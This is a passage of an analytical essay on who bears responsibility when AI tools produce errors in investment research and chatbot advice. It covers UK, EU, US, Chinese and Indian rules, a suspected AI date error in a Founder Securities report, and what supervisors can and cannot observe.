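The saver could also ask a chatbot directly whether to buy Harrow. Suppose it gives her the same wrong margin and recommends the shares, and she buys £10,000 worth at 525p. When the price falls to 485p, she loses about £760.

If the chatbot belongs to an authorised broker and its answer takes the saver's circumstances into account, the broker has given investment advice. Under EU law, using an automated system doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility to make sure its advice suits the client. A British broker must also follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The saver could complain to the ombudsman, who can order the broker to compensate her. She is therefore better protected if a broker's chatbot gives her the wrong margin than if a broker's analyst gives it to her fund manager.

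If she asks a general-purpose chatbot instead, she probably has none of these protections. Its provider is unlikely to be an authorised investment firm, and an answer to one person may not count as a recommendation for the public under the Market Abuse Regulation. Whether the provider needs a licence depends on how personal the answers are and how it presents the service. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters need not register as advisers, but a chatbot that asks about someone's savings before it answers is hard to call impersonal.

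Mills found that about 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although few know that they won't have formal routes to redress. He recommends that the FCA secure and adapt its perimeter, the boundary between activities it regulates and those it doesn't. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months of the July report, which means by early January 2027.

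### Who firms and regulators think should answer

Regulators and the firms they supervise disagree about who should be responsible for AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Regulators most often said (38%) that the regulated firm should have primary responsibility. Only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors preferred to decide case by case, and were more than twice as likely as regulators to support shared responsibility.

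The survey covers all of finance, from lending to payments, and records opinions rather than law. Existing law on signed research reports is much closer to the regulators' view. A broker that expects its AI supplier to share the blame would need to put that in the contract, because a regulator wouldn't divide the blame between them.

### AI rules for analysts in China and India

In India and China, authorities have addressed analysts' use of AI more directly.

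| Place | Who stands behind a report | Rule or guidance written for AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The broker and the people it names | A disclosure duty in the AI Act, which may not cover research for clients |
| UK | The broker, the people it names and a senior manager | None specific to research |
| US | The broker, its supervisor and the analyst who certifies | FINRA guidance that existing rules apply |
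| China | The broker and the analyst who signs | Advice from the industry association |
| India | The registered analyst or firm | Responsibility for AI use, and disclosure to clients |

In December 2024 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, amended its rules to make research analysts who use AI solely responsible for the resulting research, however little they use it. Since January 2025 analysts have had to tell clients how far they rely on AI. They must keep for at least five years signed and dated reports, with the reasons for each recommendation. The disclosure may be of limited use, because an analyst can satisfy the requirement with one standard sentence that gives no information about a particular report.

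China's October 2026 ban on adopting unverified AI output is advisory. It appears in a statistical report that the Securities Association of China sent to brokers. *个别分析师发表片面观点！中证协点名研报乱象，杜绝博眼球行为*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, describes the report's proposals as suggestions for firms' reference. The association also advised brokers to set up internal controls that test AI output for truth, logic and compliance. A columnist for the same newspaper, republished by Eastmoney, calls the ban a red line but notes that China's existing rules on research practice contain nothing specific about AI. He argues that whoever signs a report remains responsible for it, and that analysts don't need to write more but must check more closely.

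Brokers probably do not have enough people to do the checking. Chinese brokers published 205,503 research reports in 2025 and employed 308 quality reviewers at the end of that year, according to 证券时报. That is about 670 reports per reviewer, or nearly three every working day. If AI doubled the number of reports, each reviewer would have to check more than five a day. So far the number of reports has been falling, by 11.5% in 2025.

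After China reformed the fees that mutual funds pay, brokers' commission income from those funds fell in 2025 to half its 2021 level. The association reports that the lower income reduced research staff and harmed the quality of their work. A change in payment rules also left brokers in Europe with less money for research after 2018. The columnist warns that brokers under this financial pressure may use AI to mass-produce poor reports.

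### Errors in published reports, and the lack of penalties

The best-documented suspected case of an AI error in published research also comes from China. On 9 June 2026, the broker Founder Securities published a weekly property report that attributed housing measures from a State Council meeting on 7 June 2024 to a meeting on 7 June 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, and its meeting two days earlier didn't discuss property, according to Caijing's *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026).

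People in the industry suspected AI, because language models often reproduce a passage correctly but attach the wrong date. Nobody has confirmed this, and an analyst copying from an old file could have made the same mistake. Founder had not answered a newspaper's questions when Eastmoney republished its story on 17 June, and the report had disappeared from two major data services. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, proposed three safeguards after the incident:

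- Every policy and figure in a report should carry a link to its original source.
- A person should check dates and key data, and AI should not supply them directly.
- Brokers should record each change that AI makes and which employee was responsible.

A source link would probably have exposed the Founder mistake in seconds, since the original announcement carries the date 2024.

The coverage mentions no penalty for the error. The regulator in Hunan province had already penalised Founder in January 2024 because staff had leaked the contents of reports before publication, recommended shares privately and published views without an analyst's qualification, according to iFeng's *虚构国务院楼市新政，方正证券AI写研报闹乌龙* (2026). In another recent Chinese case, two analysts at a different broker went to prison for taking 180,000 and 50,000 yuan to promote a company's shares. These penalties were for misconduct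 and missing controls rather than factual errors. If a regulator punished an AI error, it would probably be because the broker's review had failed.

American enforcement has dealt with false marketing, which is easier to prove than careless checking. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

Errors may be common despite the lack of penalties. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey in which more than six in ten financial professionals believed that an AI error had reached material for clients. The headline overstates this result, because respondents reported beliefs rather than confirmed errors, and several may have worked for the same firm. But even a much lower true figure would be large compared with the number of known cases. Brokers can correct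 a wrong margin in the next report without telling a regulator, and clients who lose £40 have no way to trace the loss to the error.

### Whether MiFID II needs rewriting for AI

Ghetti and colleagues want the EU to replace MiFID II with a "MiFID III" that contains binding rules on AI. Their argument has four steps:

- MiFID II sets the results that firms must achieve, such as suitable advice, but not how they design, test or document an AI model.
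- ESMA has published guidance on these matters, but firms can't be fined simply for ignoring guidance.
- The AI Act does have detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. But its high-risk list includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing, and leaves out investment advice and portfolio management.
- Developers whose tools increasingly affect investors are outside MiFID II.

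The EU could instead add investment services to the AI Act's high-risk list. Ghetti and colleagues consider this too blunt, because the Act already conflicts in places with banking and financial rules. They would rather make ESMA's guidance law by writing it into MiFID.

The opposing view is that existing duties already apply to whatever tool a firm uses. The FCA says that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime has helped it keep pace with AI. Firms and others who responded to Mills wanted clearer guidance on these rules rather than new ones. Firms have an interest in avoiding new obligations, but Mills, who does not, also found the overall framework sound. However, his review concerns retail finance. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that wholesale markets, which include most broker research, were outside its scope except where they affect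 retail customers.

The pace of AI development is another reason not to rewrite the rules. MiFID II took more than three years to go from adoption to application, while AI companies released more than 20 leading models in the few months of Mills's review. Detailed rules about model design would probably be out of date before they took effect, whereas a duty to take reasonable care can also apply to new tools.

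The Harrow example suggests that existing law is adequate for deciding who is responsible for a signed report, so naming the broker again in a MiFID III would add little. The case for reform is stronger on traceability. A broker must be able to justify its "buy" rating, but the rules on recommendations don't specifically require it to keep the model's answer, the instructions behind it or the version of the model. Without those records, a regulator may be unable to tell whether the analyst misread the accounts or never opened them. The EU could fix this with a short record-keeping rule. Binding rules for investment firms wouldn't cover general-purpose chatbots unless the EU also widened MiFID's scope, which is a separate decision.

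### What supervisors can observe

For published research, EU rules require a broker to list its recommendations on a company over the past 12 months and to publish quarterly the share of its ratings that are "buy", "hold" and "sell". A supervisor could use these lists to find companies on which many brokers changed their ratings in the same direction within a few days. But this would be weak evidence that the brokers used the same model, since they may all have reacted sensibly to the same financial results.

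Shared mistakes would be more revealing. Suppose each of three brokers has an independent 2% chance of misstating Harrow's margin. The chance that all three misstate it is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the chance that they give the same wrong figure is even smaller. If all three reports wrongly put the margin at 12%, the mistake very likely has a common source. That source might be a shared model or a data supplier, so the supervisor would also need to know which tools each broker used.

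Supervisors could ask firms for records of their AI use. A new section on generative AI in FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that brokers log prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when (Mayer Brown, *FINRA Publishes 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) advises British firms to consider mapping how much autonomy they give AI. Each firm is likely to keep such logs and maps in its own format, which would make them slow to compare.

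Supervisors know more about which suppliers firms depend on. Since 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and provide it to supervisors. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical and placed them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI laboratory. A register may understate a firm's dependence on an AI model, because a broker that buys a research tool from a data company may not know whose model the tool uses.

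The Cambridge survey provides a rough measure of that dependence.

| Supplier | Financial firms that use it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% |
| Google (AI models) | 57% |
| Anthropic | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 15% |
| The three largest cloud providers together | More than 80% |

At least 33% of firms must use both OpenAI and Google, since 76% and 57% add up to 133%. A firm that can switch between them is less exposed to a failure at either, though not necessarily to errors that their models share. The survey doesn't show how much of each firm's work depends on a supplier, or how many of the firms produce research.

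Mills concludes that supervising one firm at a time is no longer enough, because a change to a widely used model could affect many firms at once. He wants the FCA to use AI itself to find patterns across firms. In the Cambridge survey, only 20% of regulators reported advanced use of AI, compared with 40% of financial firms. Of the regulators, 31% were testing or using AI to monitor markets and detect misconduct, and nearly a quarter used no general-purpose AI models.

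### What supervisors cannot observe

Analysis that an asset manager produces for itself leaves far fewer traces. The rules on recommendations apply only to research meant for the public or for distribution to clients, so an in-house memo needs no named author, rating history or statement of sources. It can also be wrong without any outsider noticing. The use of AI for in-house analysis is probably growing. Chepkova reports that most of the large managers in Substantive Research's survey already have company-wide AI systems, and just over a quarter have adopted or are evaluating AI platforms built for investment research.

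A supervisor can inspect a manager and ask for its memos, but only if the supervisor has a reason to look and the manager has kept them. Approval procedures may help, because a fifth of the managers in that survey spent more than six months on approval, compliance and onboarding before using their AI systems and should have records of which tools they allowed. Those records won't show what a model generated about Harrow for a portfolio manager on a particular morning.

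EU and British investment firms report their transactions to regulators, with a code for the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. If a portfolio manager reads an AI memo and then decides to buy, the code identifies her but not the model. A supervisor might see twenty managers buy Harrow on the same day, but couldn't tell from the reports whether they had used the same model, read the same broker's research or reached the same conclusion independently.

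Chatbot conversations are even harder to monitor. The AI company may have a record of what its chatbot told thousands of savers about Harrow, but a financial regulator has no routine access to the records of a company it doesn't supervise. The FCA would therefore find it easier to discover a wrong margin published by one small broker than the same error repeated by a popular chatbot for a week.

### How the payment rules affect the view

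The payment rules give supervisors information about research that clients fund. If a British manager pays for research and trade execution together and charges clients for an AI research service, the service should appear in its budget and cost records. Under the lighter EU rules, a supervisor may see only the total spent on research, or no figure at all. Managers who pay with their own money provide the least information, since they can record a broker's report, an AI subscription and an office lease together as overheads.

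The rules also influence where analysis takes place. Managers who pay for research with their own money have more reason than those who pay jointly to replace a broker's report with their own AI analysis. When they do, supervisors lose a dated document with a named author and get nothing in its place. Joint payment in the EU may therefore keep more research visible to supervisors, even as it hides the price. Separate payment was supposed to make the market more transparent, but it may do the opposite once managers can generate their own analysis cheaply.

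Managers could collect some of the missing information during the annual quality review. They already have to assess each provider, so they could also record whether its research was AI-assisted or AI-written and, if the provider disclosed it, whose model it used. ESMA could include this in any guidelines on the review, and the answers would be ready for its 2028 report on research payments. But the review covers only research that managers buy from others, so supervisors would have to ask managers separately about the analysis they produce themselves.
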